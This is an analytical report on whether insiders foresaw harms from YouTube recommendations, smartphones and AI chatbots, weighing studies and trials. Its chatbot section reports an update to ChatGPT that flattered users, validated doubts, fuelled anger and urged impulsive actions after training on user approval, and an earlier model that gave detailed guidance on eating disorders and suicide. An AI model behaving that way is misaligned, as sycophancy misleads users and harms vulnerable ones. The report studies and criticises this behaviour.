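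Before leaving Google in 2016, Yonatan Zunger, a privacy engineer, proposed that YouTube keep videos that came close to breaking its rules on the site but stop recommending them. He argued that people who make such videos quickly learn what the rules allow and go right up to the limit. The head of YouTube policy received the proposal, and the company turned it down. Another employee wanted to track the popularity of troubling videos in a spreadsheet and got much the same response.

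Around early 2018 a third employee grouped together videos from the "alt-right", a loose far-right movement that includes white nationalists, as if they were one of YouTube's official categories. The category ranked alongside music, sports and gaming in engagement. This is hard to reconcile with outside data from the same period, in which far-right channels made up well under 1% of Americans' viewing time. The employee may have used a broad definition, or a measure of engagement that gave weight to comments, which were unusually common on alt-right videos. The exercise showed that the videos were popular but did not establish that recommendations were the cause.

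YouTube denied that it put engagement first and said that "generally extreme content does not perform well on the platform". Its officials also told the New York Times that in internal tests, people who watched one extreme video got more moderate recommendations on average. They declined to share the data, according to Hmm Daily's *Shocking YouTube Defense Makes No Sense* (2019).

### The January 2019 change

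On 25 January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and fewer that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were fake miracle cures, claims that the earth is flat, and false accounts of the 9/11 attacks. The change would affect less than 1% of videos, starting with a very small set in the United States. People could still find the videos by searching, and YouTube could still recommend them to a channel's subscribers.

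This was close to what Zunger had proposed at least two years earlier. Outside pressure probably influenced the timing, since the announcement came a day after a critical BuzzFeed article (Kelleher 2019, *Up Next*).

In June, YouTube's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* reported that the time Americans spent watching such videos through recommendations had fallen by more than 50%. In December, YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility* (2019) reported a 70% drop, but only for recommendations from channels that viewers didn't subscribe to. If half of the recommended viewing had come from subscribers and stayed the same, the overall drop would have been 35%.

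Chaslot also co-wrote the best outside check, *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos* (Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid, 2020). The researchers collected more than 8 million recommendations between October 2018 and February 2020. They started each day from the latest videos on more than 1,000 popular news and information channels, and used software to estimate the share of recommended videos that promoted conspiracy theories. That share peaked at almost 10% around the end of 2018 and briefly fell to 3% in mid-2019.

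YouTube's claim of a large reduction was therefore roughly right, at least at first. But when the researchers gave more weight to recommendations beside popular videos, the share climbed again after May 2019. By early 2020 it was only 40% below its level when YouTube announced the change. Five channels that mostly mixed legitimate videos with conspiracy theories now accounted for a quarter of the conspiracy recommendations, up from less than 0.5%. This resembles the behavior Zunger described, although the researchers could not tell whether video makers had adapted or YouTube had relaxed its standards.

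### Who watches extreme videos

*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) examined whether recommendations were drawing people to such channels. From July to December 2020, 1,181 American adults used a browser extension that recorded what they watched and what YouTube suggested to them. The researchers looked for two kinds of channel. "Alternative" channels, of which Joe Rogan's was the most prominent, presented discredited views as unfairly marginalized. "Extremist" channels included that of the white supremacist David Duke.

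Only 6% of participants watched any video from an extremist channel, and 0.6% of participants, the equivalent of about seven people, accounted for 80% of the time spent watching these videos. Most views came from people who already subscribed to a channel of the same kind, and about half came through other websites. People who watched extremist videos without subscribing to any such channel spent an average of about two seconds a week on them.

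Chen and colleagues also defined a "rabbit hole", the popular name for a gradual slide into extreme material, by adding one condition at a time.

| Condition | Participants | Share of all video visits |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 7.3% | 0.17% |
| The recommendation led to a more extreme type of channel | 5.4% | 0.07% |
| The person didn't subscribe to that channel | 4.7% | 0.02% |
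| The person didn't subscribe to any channel of that type | 3.0% | 0.01% |

These events made up a small share of viewing, but 3% of 10 million users would be 300,000 people, and the researchers consider their count a lower bound. Most of these people reached an alternative channel, since only 1% of participants reached an extremist one this way. The researchers counted people who opened a video, whether or not they agreed with it.

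The concentration among committed viewers fits how YouTube's recommendations work. The system suggests videos similar to what a person already watches, so it promoted alternative videos mainly to people who had already chosen them. Someone watching mainstream news or cooking videos will rarely see an extremist one. On alternative channels' videos, nearly half of the recommendations led to other alternative videos.

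### Separating taste from recommendations

A person who watches one far-right video after another may be following YouTube's suggestions or their own taste. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) separated these two influences in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, using automated accounts that copied the viewing histories of real Americans.

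Four accounts watched the same 60 videos from one person's history, so YouTube had the same information about each. One account then watched the person's next 60 videos. The other three watched only what YouTube recommended. One chose the top video in the sidebar, another chose a random video from the sidebar, and the third chose a random video from the homepage. The researchers did this for 125 histories, 93 of them from heavy viewers of far-right videos.

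On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real people had. The gap was widest for the heaviest far-right viewers. For people who watched centrist news, the recommendations stayed roughly nonpartisan. In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right suggestions had almost disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, though a few remained on the homepage after 90.

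This is strong evidence that YouTube was not pushing far-right viewers further than they would have gone on their own. It is weaker evidence about how they became far-right viewers, because earlier recommendations may have helped shape the tastes the researchers used as their baseline.

Haroon and colleagues were more critical of the algorithm. In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023), they used 100,000 automated accounts to test it and argued that it did direct right-wing users to extreme videos. But the recommendations to very right-wing accounts were slanted from the start, and their average slant rose only from 0.77 to 0.79, on a scale from −1 to +1, as the accounts followed one suggestion after another.

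The paper *Systematic review* likewise found that six of seven studies of YouTube implicated its recommendations in pathways to extremist videos. Such pathways can exist even if few viewers follow them. One of the six studies, for example, found extremist material within two clicks of videos made to counter extremism, but this doesn't show how many viewers made those clicks.

### Changing the recommendations

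Even people who follow such a path may not change their minds. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with a total of 8,883 people, for which the researchers built a copy of YouTube. In the first three, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more from real YouTube recommendations that the researchers had rearranged. Some people got an even mix of liberal and conservative videos. For others, three out of four recommendations agreed with the video they had just watched.

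The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had little effect on their opinions. Most of the differences were too small to distinguish from zero. The exceptions came from one of the minimum wage experiments, where some groups moved 0.03 to 0.05 towards the conservative end of a 0-to-1 scale. In the fourth experiment, people watched minimum wage videos that either became steadily more extreme or stayed at the same level, and the increase in extremity made no detectable difference.

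This design has the advantage of not depending on how YouTube's algorithm worked at the time, because the researchers deliberately made the recommendations more slanted. But participants watched for an average of only 23 minutes, and for ethical reasons the researchers used subjects such as the minimum wage rather than white nationalism, so the results are weak evidence about recruitment into extremist movements.

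The experiments could also have missed a rare but severe harm. If recommendations radicalized one viewer in 1,000, that would be about nine of the 8,883 participants, far too few to move an average. The same rate would mean 250,000 people among the roughly 250 million Americans who use YouTube.

### The evidence from before 2019

Chen and colleagues, like the researchers who ran the two studies with automated accounts and the experiments, collected their data after YouTube changed its recommendations. A correct warning could therefore look false because the company had acted on it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that susceptible viewers may already have been radicalized before 2019. They found that people who had expressed hostility to women in a 2018 survey watched far more alternative and extremist videos in 2020 than other participants did. That hostility predated the recorded viewing,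 but earlier YouTube videos could have encouraged it.

The best evidence on the earlier period is *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* by Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2020), which used the browsing records of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019. The far-right audience stayed at about 0.05% of users and shrank slightly after 2016, whereas it should have grown if YouTube had been converting ordinary viewers in large numbers. However, far-right videos' share of viewing time rose from 0.17% to 0.30%, which suggests that a small audience was watching more rather than gaining many new members.

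The size of a group can stay stable while its members change. From one month to the next, about 1% of people who had mainly watched centrist news channels switched to mainly far-right ones. Those switches would add up quickly if they lasted. But one minute of news viewing was enough to put a person in a group for the month, so some switches may reflect a single video. People also moved from right to left more often than from left to right.

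The records show which page came before each video, but not which recommendations people saw. About 36% of far-right views followed another YouTube video and 8% followed the homepage, so recommendations could account for up to about 44%. The equivalent figures were 51% for left-leaning mainstream channels and 41% for centrist ones, so far-right channels didn't depend unusually heavily on recommendations. These figures are rough because the records covered only desktop computers and videos could be misclassified when people had several tabs open.

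Far-right videos were also no more common towards the end of long viewing sessions, although they should have been if each suggestion were more extreme than the last. This doesn't rule out a change in people's viewing over months. People who mainly watched far-right channels were three times as likely as the average YouTube user to visit far-right websites, which suggests that their interest wasn't confined to YouTube.

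Two other sources are more favorable to the critics. *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Ribeiro et al., 2019) studied comments on 349 channels and found that people who commented on milder anti-progressive channels often went on to comment on alt-right ones. The comments went back well before the change, but the recommendation data came from mid-2019, after it. YouTube was then recommending alt-right channels to viewers of the milder ones, though the study found no direct recommendations from mainstream news to the alt-right. A Wall Street Journal feature in February 2018, before the change, reported that YouTube typically echoed users' political biases, often with more extreme videos. Neither source can show what those viewers would have watched without the recommendations.

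### Promoting videos and converting viewers

Evidence partly supports the insiders' claim that YouTube promoted conspiracy theories and extreme videos. In late 2018, nearly one in ten recommendations from popular news and information channels led to a conspiracy video, and that share fell when YouTube changed the system. The drop also supports Zunger's proposed remedy. But many of these videos were about aliens or biblical prophecy, so the figure doesn't measure political extremism. Chaslot believed the goal of maximizing viewing time was the cause, but this remains unconfirmed because YouTube has not published the tests that could show it.

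The evidence does not support the claim that recommendations radicalized ordinary viewers in large numbers. The later studies alone couldn't settle this, but the browsing records from 2016 to 2018 also show no sign of it. Insiders deserve only part of the blame for this prediction, since its strongest version came from Tufekci. The closest statement from inside the company was a boast. *How YouTube's algorithms to keep us watching are helping to radicalise viewers* (Ditum, 2019) quotes the Google researcher Minmin Chen as saying that a new algorithm could "lead the users towards a different state". She was describing an algorithm meant to broaden people's tastes, not warning of harm.

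Outside researchers can't test whether YouTube radicalized a small number of people before 2019, because they can't recreate the old algorithm. Some people, such as Caleb Cain, have described this happening to them. If YouTube kept its records, it could compare people who had no earlier interest in extreme videos but differed, by chance, in how often the system recommended such videos to them.

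## Smartphones, attention and sleep

Outsiders have seen far less internal research from phone makers than from Meta. Apple makes the iPhone and its software, and Google makes Android, the software on most other phones. The public record of what their staff foresaw consists mainly of one slide deck from 2013 and the recollections of a few designers. Most of the recollections date from 2017 or later, when phone addiction was already a common subject in the news.

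### Tristan Harris's slides

In February 2013 Tristan Harris, a product manager at Google, sent about ten colleagues a 141-slide presentation, *A Call to Minimize Distraction and Respect Users’ Attention*. Harris (2013) argued that a handful of designers at Google, Apple and Facebook were deciding how millions of people used their attention, and that their products exploited weaknesses in human judgment. A notification about a photo seems to offer a quick glance, but opening it can lead to 20 minutes on Facebook. Checking email resembles playing a slot machine, because people can't predict when something good will turn up. Suggested videos keep people on YouTube until 2 or 3 in the morning. Harris wrote that teenagers' texting was "destroying our kids' ability to focus".

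Harris was describing harm that he thought was already happening, but he hadn't measured it. He estimated the number of Google's interruptions, at more than 11 billion a day, but not their effects. He asked the company to interrupt people less often, deliver notifications in batches by default, and set up a design ethics team.

Newton's *Google’s new focus on well-being started five years ago with this presentation* reports that tens of thousands of employees eventually saw the slides and some cited them in arguments over features meant to hold users' attention, but that "little direct action" followed. Chris Messina, a former colleague, told Newton that top executives were then preoccupied with the threat from Facebook. Harris became Google's design ethicist, but he said in the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google manager leads a drive to rein in the pernicious impact* (2019) that the company had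 adopted none of his recommendations, "not because they were a greedy corporation, but it just wasn't a priority".

### What the iPhone's designers said later

Imran Chaudhri, one of six people who designed the iPhone's interface, makes the clearest claim to have foreseen that the phone would be distracting. In *The iPhone's original UI designer on Apple's greatest flaws* (Schwab, 2018), he recalled taking an early prototype home, where messages from friends around the world kept making it ping and light up. He concluded that the phone needed a gatekeeper and designed what became Do Not Disturb, the setting that silences notifications. When he and a few others argued for giving users more control, he said, the marketing staff objected that it would make the phone "uncool".

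Chaudhri told this story roughly ten years after the events, when it reflected well on him. The Do Not Disturb setting is some evidence for it, since people usually notice a problem before they design a remedy. But the setting isn't evidence of how much distraction he expected or what the marketing staff said.

His former colleagues remember less foresight. In June 2017 Greg Christie, who had led Apple's human interface team, called distraction "an unintended consequence" of the iPhone and said the addiction was "in retrospect" not surprising (Statt, *The creators of the iPhone are worried we're too addicted to technology*). A month earlier, at the Computer History Museum, Tony Fadell, who led the work on the phone's hardware, was asked about a device that isolates people from the world around them. He said he woke up "in cold sweats" thinking about its impact, and wondered whether his team's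 work resembled Alexander Graham Bell's or that of the inventors of nuclear weapons (Markoff, 2017, *Computing for the Whole World*).

*'Our minds can be hijacked'*, published in The Guardian in October 2017, was a long article about the second thoughts of people who had built phones and apps. In 2025 The Independent reported that Jony Ive, Apple's former design chief, said he had known before the iPhone's release that it would have "unpredicted consequences". These are regrets, not predictions. Ive's statement would be true of almost any invention, so it could not have been proved wrong.

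### The investors' letter and the screen-time tools

The best-known warning to Apple about children came from two of its shareholders. JANA Partners and CalSTRS (2018), an investment firm and the pension fund for California's teachers, owned about $2 billion in Apple shares when they wrote to the board that January. They cited research by the psychologist Jean Twenge showing that teenagers who spent five or more hours a day on electronic devices were 71% more likely to have a risk factor for suicide, and 51% more likely to sleep under seven hours, than those who spent less than one. The investors conceded that the research was not definitive. They asked Apple to contribute its own information to further studies and to let parents set up a phone according to a child's age.

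Apple replied that it "has always looked out for kids" (Reuters, *Apple Says It Looks Out for Kids*, 2018). Fadell publicly sided with the investors, according to the design magazine Surface. The letter doesn't count as an insider prediction because it came from shareholders.

Both companies introduced tools that year. Google announced its Digital Wellbeing features on 8 May, according to The Next Web's *Google aims to improve ‘Digital Wellbeing’ by reminding users to disconnect* (2018). The new version of Android could deliver notifications in a digest and turn the screen gray before bedtime. Apple's *iOS 12 introduces new features to reduce interruptions and manage Screen Time* (2018), published on 4 June, described daily limits for apps, reports on how often people picked up their phones, and a bedtime mode that hid notifications until morning. In their second letter, sent the same day,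 the investors called Apple's tools a "huge step".

The Android features resemble what Harris had proposed five years earlier. It's unclear whether his slides led to them, because other Google employees had also argued for restraint and Harris had since campaigned publicly. Chaudhri thought Apple had acted only because of bad press.

Google later gave the Senate rare figures on the effects of its tools. In *Testimony of Maggie Stanphill*, Stanphill (2019) said that app timers helped people keep to their goals 90% of the time, and that people who used the bedtime feature, Wind Down, used their phones 27% less at night. That is a much larger drop than TikTok's reminder produced among teenagers. However, people who switch on a bedtime feature already want to put the phone away, and the testimony gives no comparison group. The figure also excludes people who never change their phone's settings,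 the group Chaudhri worried about most.

### Interruptions and the mere presence of a phone

The warnings imply that notifications break people's concentration, and that phones weaken their ability to sustain attention and make them lose sleep. The investors also warned of harm to children's mental health, but Harris's slides and the designers' recollections contain almost nothing specific about this.

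The claim about interruptions has the best support. In laboratory experiments, people did worse on demanding tasks when they heard a phone notification. *Phone in the Room, Mind on the Roam*, a 2025 study, cites an experiment in which interruptions of 2.8 seconds broke people's concentration and led to more errors. In field experiments, people reported better attention when they received fewer notifications or got them in batches, as Harris proposed. The field results rely on people's own reports, but they agree with the laboratory tests. Harris and Chaudhri warned that notifications would distract people but didn't estimate how much, so these results are enough to bear out their warning.

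Academics have made the bolder claim that merely having a phone on the desk reduces people's ability to think. In two well-known experiments, people had less working memory available when their phones were nearby, even if they resisted checking them. Some later studies confirmed this, while others found no effect or gave inconsistent results. Meta-analyses conclude that there is a small effect, though this deserves only modest confidence because journals may favor positive results. None of the insiders had predicted the effect, so it isn't evidence of how accurate their predictions were.

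### Two weeks without mobile internet

*Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention* (Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative experiment on attention. The researchers recruited 467 iPhone users in the United States and Canada, with an average age of 32, who agreed to install an app that blocked all internet access on their phones for two weeks. Participants could still call, text and go online with a computer. Half began at once, and the other half served as a control group for two weeks before starting.

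Only 266 participants set up the block, and 119, about a quarter of the original group, kept it active for at least ten of the 14 days. Even so, average phone use in the group that started first fell from 314 minutes a day to 161. The main analysis included participants who hadn't complied, as long as they had completed all three surveys.

The researchers tested sustained attention by showing people a stream of pictures and asking them to press a key for cities but not for mountains. The other measures in the table are self-reported. Each effect size is the average change divided by the spread of people's changes, so the effect sizes are not directly comparable with the SD figures from the trials of quitting Facebook.

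| Outcome after two weeks | Average improvement |
|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.56 |
| Well-being | 0.45 |
| Feeling socially connected | 0.29 |
| Sustained attention | 0.23 |
| Hours of sleep | 0.14 |

Mental health improved by about 0.4 SD more than in the control group, and attention by about 0.3 SD more, according to a rough conversion from the published averages. These are large effects compared with the 0.060 SD from quitting Facebook. Part of the difference may be real, because people lost all internet access on their phones, not just one app, and spent more time socializing, exercising and being outdoors. But 83% of participants had been keen to use their phones less, and all of them knew the study was about phones and well-being. The people who dropped out had started with worse mental health and attention than those who stayed.

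Participants' expectations probably inflated some of the results. The control group also reported fewer lapses of attention than before while it was still waiting and its phones worked normally, but its score on the picture task did not improve. The task is therefore better evidence than the surveys, although people who expect to do better may also try harder on it.

Castelo and colleagues compare the improvement in attention to reversing ten years of aging, and report that symptoms of depression improved more than they typically do with antidepressants. The comparison with antidepressants is misleading because drug trials usually subtract the improvement of people who took a placebo, whereas the control group here had only waited. The researchers warn that their participants and method differ greatly from those in clinical studies.

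The trial partly supports Harris on attention. Adults concentrated somewhat better when they used their phones less, but they improved within two weeks, so phone use had not destroyed their ability to concentrate. The trial included no children, so it can't show whether younger brains are more sensitive or recover as fast.

### Sleep

The evidence on sleep is thin, given how prominently sleep featured in the warnings. In the same trial, people said they slept longer, but the effect of 0.14 was the smallest in the table. If people's reports typically varied by an hour from one survey to the next, the effect would be about eight minutes a night. The researchers asked people to recall their average sleep over the past week rather than measuring it with a device.

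The investors cited a figure that teenagers who used devices heavily were 51% more likely to sleep under seven hours. This is only a correlation, and teenagers may reach for a phone because they can't sleep. Google's 27% drop in night-time use doesn't show that phone use reduces sleep either, since a person can put down a phone and still lie awake.

Still, when Allcott, Gentzkow and Song got adults to use social media less, the adults also improved on a set of problems that included losing sleep. Phones probably make some people sleep less, and the evidence partly supports the claim. Harris's description of someone still watching at 3 a.m. surely fits some users, but nobody has shown how many. Chaudhri's remark that blinking notifications could leave a person with a sleep disorder goes well beyond this evidence.

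### School phone bans

School phone bans make it possible to test the effects of restricting phones on children, and on whole groups of friends at once. Many American schools now make students lock their phones in a pouch for the day. *The Effects of School Phone Bans* (Allcott, Baron and colleagues, 2026) compared changes at schools that adopted pouches with changes at other schools over the same period. The pouches cut students' reported personal phone use in class by 80%, according to K-12 Dive.

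In the first year, disciplinary incidents rose and students' well-being fell. The disciplinary problems later faded and the effect on well-being became positive. Average effects on test scores were close to zero, with modest gains in high schools and small losses in middle schools. Allcott and colleagues found little evidence of an effect on attendance, online bullying or how well students said they paid attention in class.

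A larger study in November 2026 found a small academic benefit. Burland, Carminucci and colleagues (2026), in *Phone-Free Schools and Achievement Growth*, followed about 3.3 million students at 4,600 schools and estimated that pouches raised math and reading achievement by about 0.01 SD a year, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 50.4th. They describe the yearly gain as one to two extra weeks of teaching and argue that the gains could add up. After five years, the student would reach the 52nd percentile if the benefit didn't fade.

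Barshay (2026), in *Three studies in a row show teeny-tiny or zero academic gains*, reports that researchers disagree about how to interpret such small effects. A school may find a small gain from a cheap policy worthwhile. But the results weaken Harris's claim about children's focus, because if phones in class were badly damaging students' concentration, removing most of them should have produced a change that students noticed.

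The results of the bans don't rule out harm from phones in general, because students got their phones back every afternoon and could use them late into the night. Schools without pouches may also have restricted phones in other ways, which would shrink the difference between the two groups. The later rise in well-being is the best evidence here that less phone use can help children's mood, though it took more than a year to appear. Matthew Gentzkow, who co-wrote the pouch study, suggested to the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences that the rise might come from a change in how students interact. These findings don't settle the dispute over phones, social media and the rise in adolescent depression.

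### Why a phone is harder to assess than one feature

Epic's staff could predict what would happen if Fortnite connected children to strangers by voice, because a single setting controlled that feature. A phone's effects are harder to predict because it has so many uses. Blocking its internet access removes both the videos that keep someone awake and the directions to a friend's house, so a trial that does this measures only the net effect. Two people can have the same screen time even if one spent it on a language course and the other on gambling. Designers at Google similarly wrote that they had found no single "lever" for well-being, such as screen time.

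The companies also share responsibility, which makes causes hard to trace. Apple and Google decide how a phone delivers notifications, but Facebook or TikTok decides how many to send. An engineer at Apple may know that phones buzz all night without knowing what the messages contain or whether anyone wanted them.

Phone makers could learn more by testing one default at a time. Google, for example, could deliver notifications in batches by default to a random group of new users, leave the rest with the usual settings, and compare the two groups' sleep, concentration and phone use at night. The test would include people who never open the settings menu, whom the studies of volunteers mostly miss.

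## AI chatbots: what staff and advisers foresaw

The makers of AI chatbots can talk to the product before anyone else does, whereas phone makers couldn't know what other companies' apps would do with notifications. Several of the clearest warnings about chatbots came from employees who had talked to them before release. People use chatbots as AI companions, for friendship, romance or emotional support, and as AI advisors, for guidance on health, money or relationships. Many use ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, for both.

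### Warnings before ChatGPT

In 2020 OpenAI was selling other companies access to its language models, the programs that generate a chatbot's replies. One customer was Replika, an app for creating AI friends. Artem Rodichev, Replika's former head of AI, said many users fell in love with their companions. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on social media that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal tendencies. This account comes from *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

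Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the company's model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger and some colleagues thought it was risky to let Replika use the technology, while others argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for "adult content".

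Krueger told the Times that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She said this in 2025, after users had died, so hindsight may have made the foresight seem clearer than it was. But her recollection has much more support than those of the iPhone's designers, because employees had argued about such harm in memos and on Slack at the time, and Krueger had run tests.

In December 2021 DeepMind, an AI lab owned by Google's parent company, published a more general forecast. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* warned that people would think of chatbots as humanlike and trust them too much, even if they knew they were talking to a machine. Its example was a chatbot that tells an anxious user it is a fully qualified therapist. The paper called this an "anticipated risk" and did not estimate how likely it was.

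### OpenAI's forecast of emotional reliance

In May 2024 OpenAI gave a live demonstration of a voice mode for its new model, GPT-4o. The voice sighed, paused for breath and became so flirtatious that OpenAI cut the sound. Some outside testers with early access told the chatbot "I'll miss you" when testing ended.

In August 2024 OpenAI published the *GPT-4o System Card*, a report on the model's safety that included a short passage on emotional reliance. Testers had used language that suggested a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI wrote that people might form social relationships with the AI and need less human company, which could benefit lonely people but might affect healthy relationships. It added that a humanlike voice might make people more likely to treat the model as human, and that they could come to depend on a model that remembered personal details.

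Almost every sentence of the passage contains "might", "may" or "could", so no single result could prove it wrong. Researchers can still check three of its claims: that users will become attached to the chatbot, that it will replace some of their contact with people, and that a humanlike voice will make them more attached.

### The OpenAI and MIT trial

OpenAI's safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began checking within months. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial in which 981 adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. A third had text only, a third a voice with a professional manner, and a third a more expressive, engaging voice. Within each version, some people discussed a set personal topic each day, some a set impersonal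 one, and the rest whatever they liked.

By the end of the trial, participants were very slightly less lonely and socialized slightly less with other people than at the start. Neither change is strong evidence of ChatGPT's effects, because the trial had no group that went without a chatbot. Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both.

By the end of the trial, people who had spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, socialized less and were more emotionally dependent on it. This is the trial's best-known result, but it is only a correlation, because people chose how long they talked; the researchers assigned only the version and the topic. Lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), found that people who socialized less at the start went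 on to use the chatbot slightly more. The researchers adjusted for how lonely and sociable people had been at the start, but not for changes in their lives during the month.

The forecast about voice did poorly. Among people in the trial who used the chatbot for the same length of time, those using either voice were a little less lonely and less dependent on it than those using text. The advantage shrank among heavier users, and heavy users of the professional voice socialized less than heavy users of text. Hill and Valentino-DeVries oversimplify these results when they say that voice mode made no difference.

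That comparison may also understate the harm from voice. People using the engaging voice spent an average of 6.2 minutes a day with the chatbot, compared with 4.4 minutes for people using text. If an engaging voice does harm mainly by keeping people talking, comparing people who spent the same amount of time would miss most of that harm.

Phang and colleagues used software to look for emotional cues, such as pet names or requests for support, in about 400,000 ChatGPT conversations from ordinary users. Most cues were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text ones. These figures alone could not show whether voice made people emotional or emotional people chose voice. When the researchers assigned voice at random in the trial, they found no clear sign that it made people emotional, so emotional users had probably been choosing it.

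Phang and colleagues also studied about 6,000 heavy users of voice mode. Most of them rarely or never showed a given emotional cue, but for a small number it appeared in more than half of their conversations. This suggests that any harm from attachment falls on a small minority, and a trial of 981 people would include few of them. The trial's participants averaged 5.3 minutes of use a day, and even the heaviest user averaged under 28, so it can't show what happens to someone who confides in a chatbot for hours every day.

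The safety researchers concluded that OpenAI should prompt people in very long sessions to take a break. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the company didn't act on the idea until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users. The colleagues were right that the study hadn't shown that long sessions cause harm. But a reminder would have been easy to add, and OpenAI could have tried it in an A/B test. It might have achieved little, as TikTok's reminder did.

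### The April 2025 update

OpenAI published the trial in March 2025. That month, chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders were getting strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. The company was then preparing another update to GPT-4o.

OpenAI's own review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the company trained these updates. The model answers a prompt several times, a set of reward signals scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Users tend to give a thumbs-up to replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, a model's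 tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests.

Engineers made many versions of the update and picked the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then A/B tested these on small groups of users. Four employees told the Times that users preferred the replies of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, OpenAI treated the share of people who returned each day or week as an important measure of success.

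HH also had to pass what the company calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it behaves. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said HH felt off because it did too much to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI released it anyway, completing the rollout on Friday 25 April.

Users complained at once about ChatGPT's absurd flattery. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI later acknowledged that the updated model had also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

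### Why the numbers won

According to OpenAI's review, the automated tests looked good and users in the A/B tests liked the model, but a few experts had negative impressions that the company could not quantify. OpenAI went with the users, and wrote in the review that "this was the wrong call".

The A/B test results were weaker evidence than they seemed, because the test repeated the flaw in the training. OpenAI had trained the model partly to win users' approval, then tested it by checking whether users approved. If people enjoy flattery, a flattering model will easily pass that test, however many users take part. The vibe check was the only step at which someone asked whether users should be getting these answers.

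OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy among its checks before release, although it had published guidelines against it. Such a test might involve giving the model the same weak business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and checking whether it praises the user's version more. OpenAI's researchers were studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The company's safety tests mostly covered the help a malicious user might get from the model. Anthropic, a competitor, had built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

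The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, the testers had identified sycophancy, and OpenAI's review makes the warning sound vaguer than it was.

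Either way, it was clear within two days that the testers had been right about the model. Their task was much easier than that of Instagram's researchers, because they were judging the chatbot's replies and not its effect on users' lives. Their being right does not show whether HH harmed anyone, and that is unlikely to become clear because HH was the default version for only a few days.

OpenAI withdrew HH and replaced it with the version from March, which was also sycophantic. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". The March version remained the default until August, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, which was less validating.

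OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when A/B tests look good. It had said in an earlier notice, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That is an improvement, but satisfaction is still a poor guide to harm, because a person who has become dependent on a chatbot may be very satisfied with it.

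### Signs of distress among ChatGPT's users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gave the company's first estimates of how many users showed signs of serious distress. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time.

| What the conversations showed | Share of weekly users | Equivalent number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
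| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

One person can appear in more than one row. The figures are also easily skewed, as OpenAI says, because such conversations are rare. If its software wrongly flagged seven in every 10,000 users, false alarms alone would produce the whole 0.07%. The software will also have missed some people, and others in distress never mention it to a chatbot.

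Even perfect counts would not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Any popular product has users with psychosis or suicidal thoughts, and some people may turn to a chatbot because they are already ill. One check would be whether rates of distress fell after August 2025, when GPT-5 replaced the more sycophantic model. But OpenAI was not searching conversations for distress that spring, so it has published no earlier figure for comparison.

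The same document gives better evidence of how the models responded. On more than 1,000 conversations about suicide and self-harm, the August version of GPT-5 gave the kind of answer OpenAI wanted 77% of the time, and the October version did so 91% of the time. Clinicians who reviewed real responses found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from the newer model than from GPT-4o, although any two clinicians agreed only about three-quarters of the time. The conversations were deliberately hard, so ordinary users would have received far fewer bad answers.

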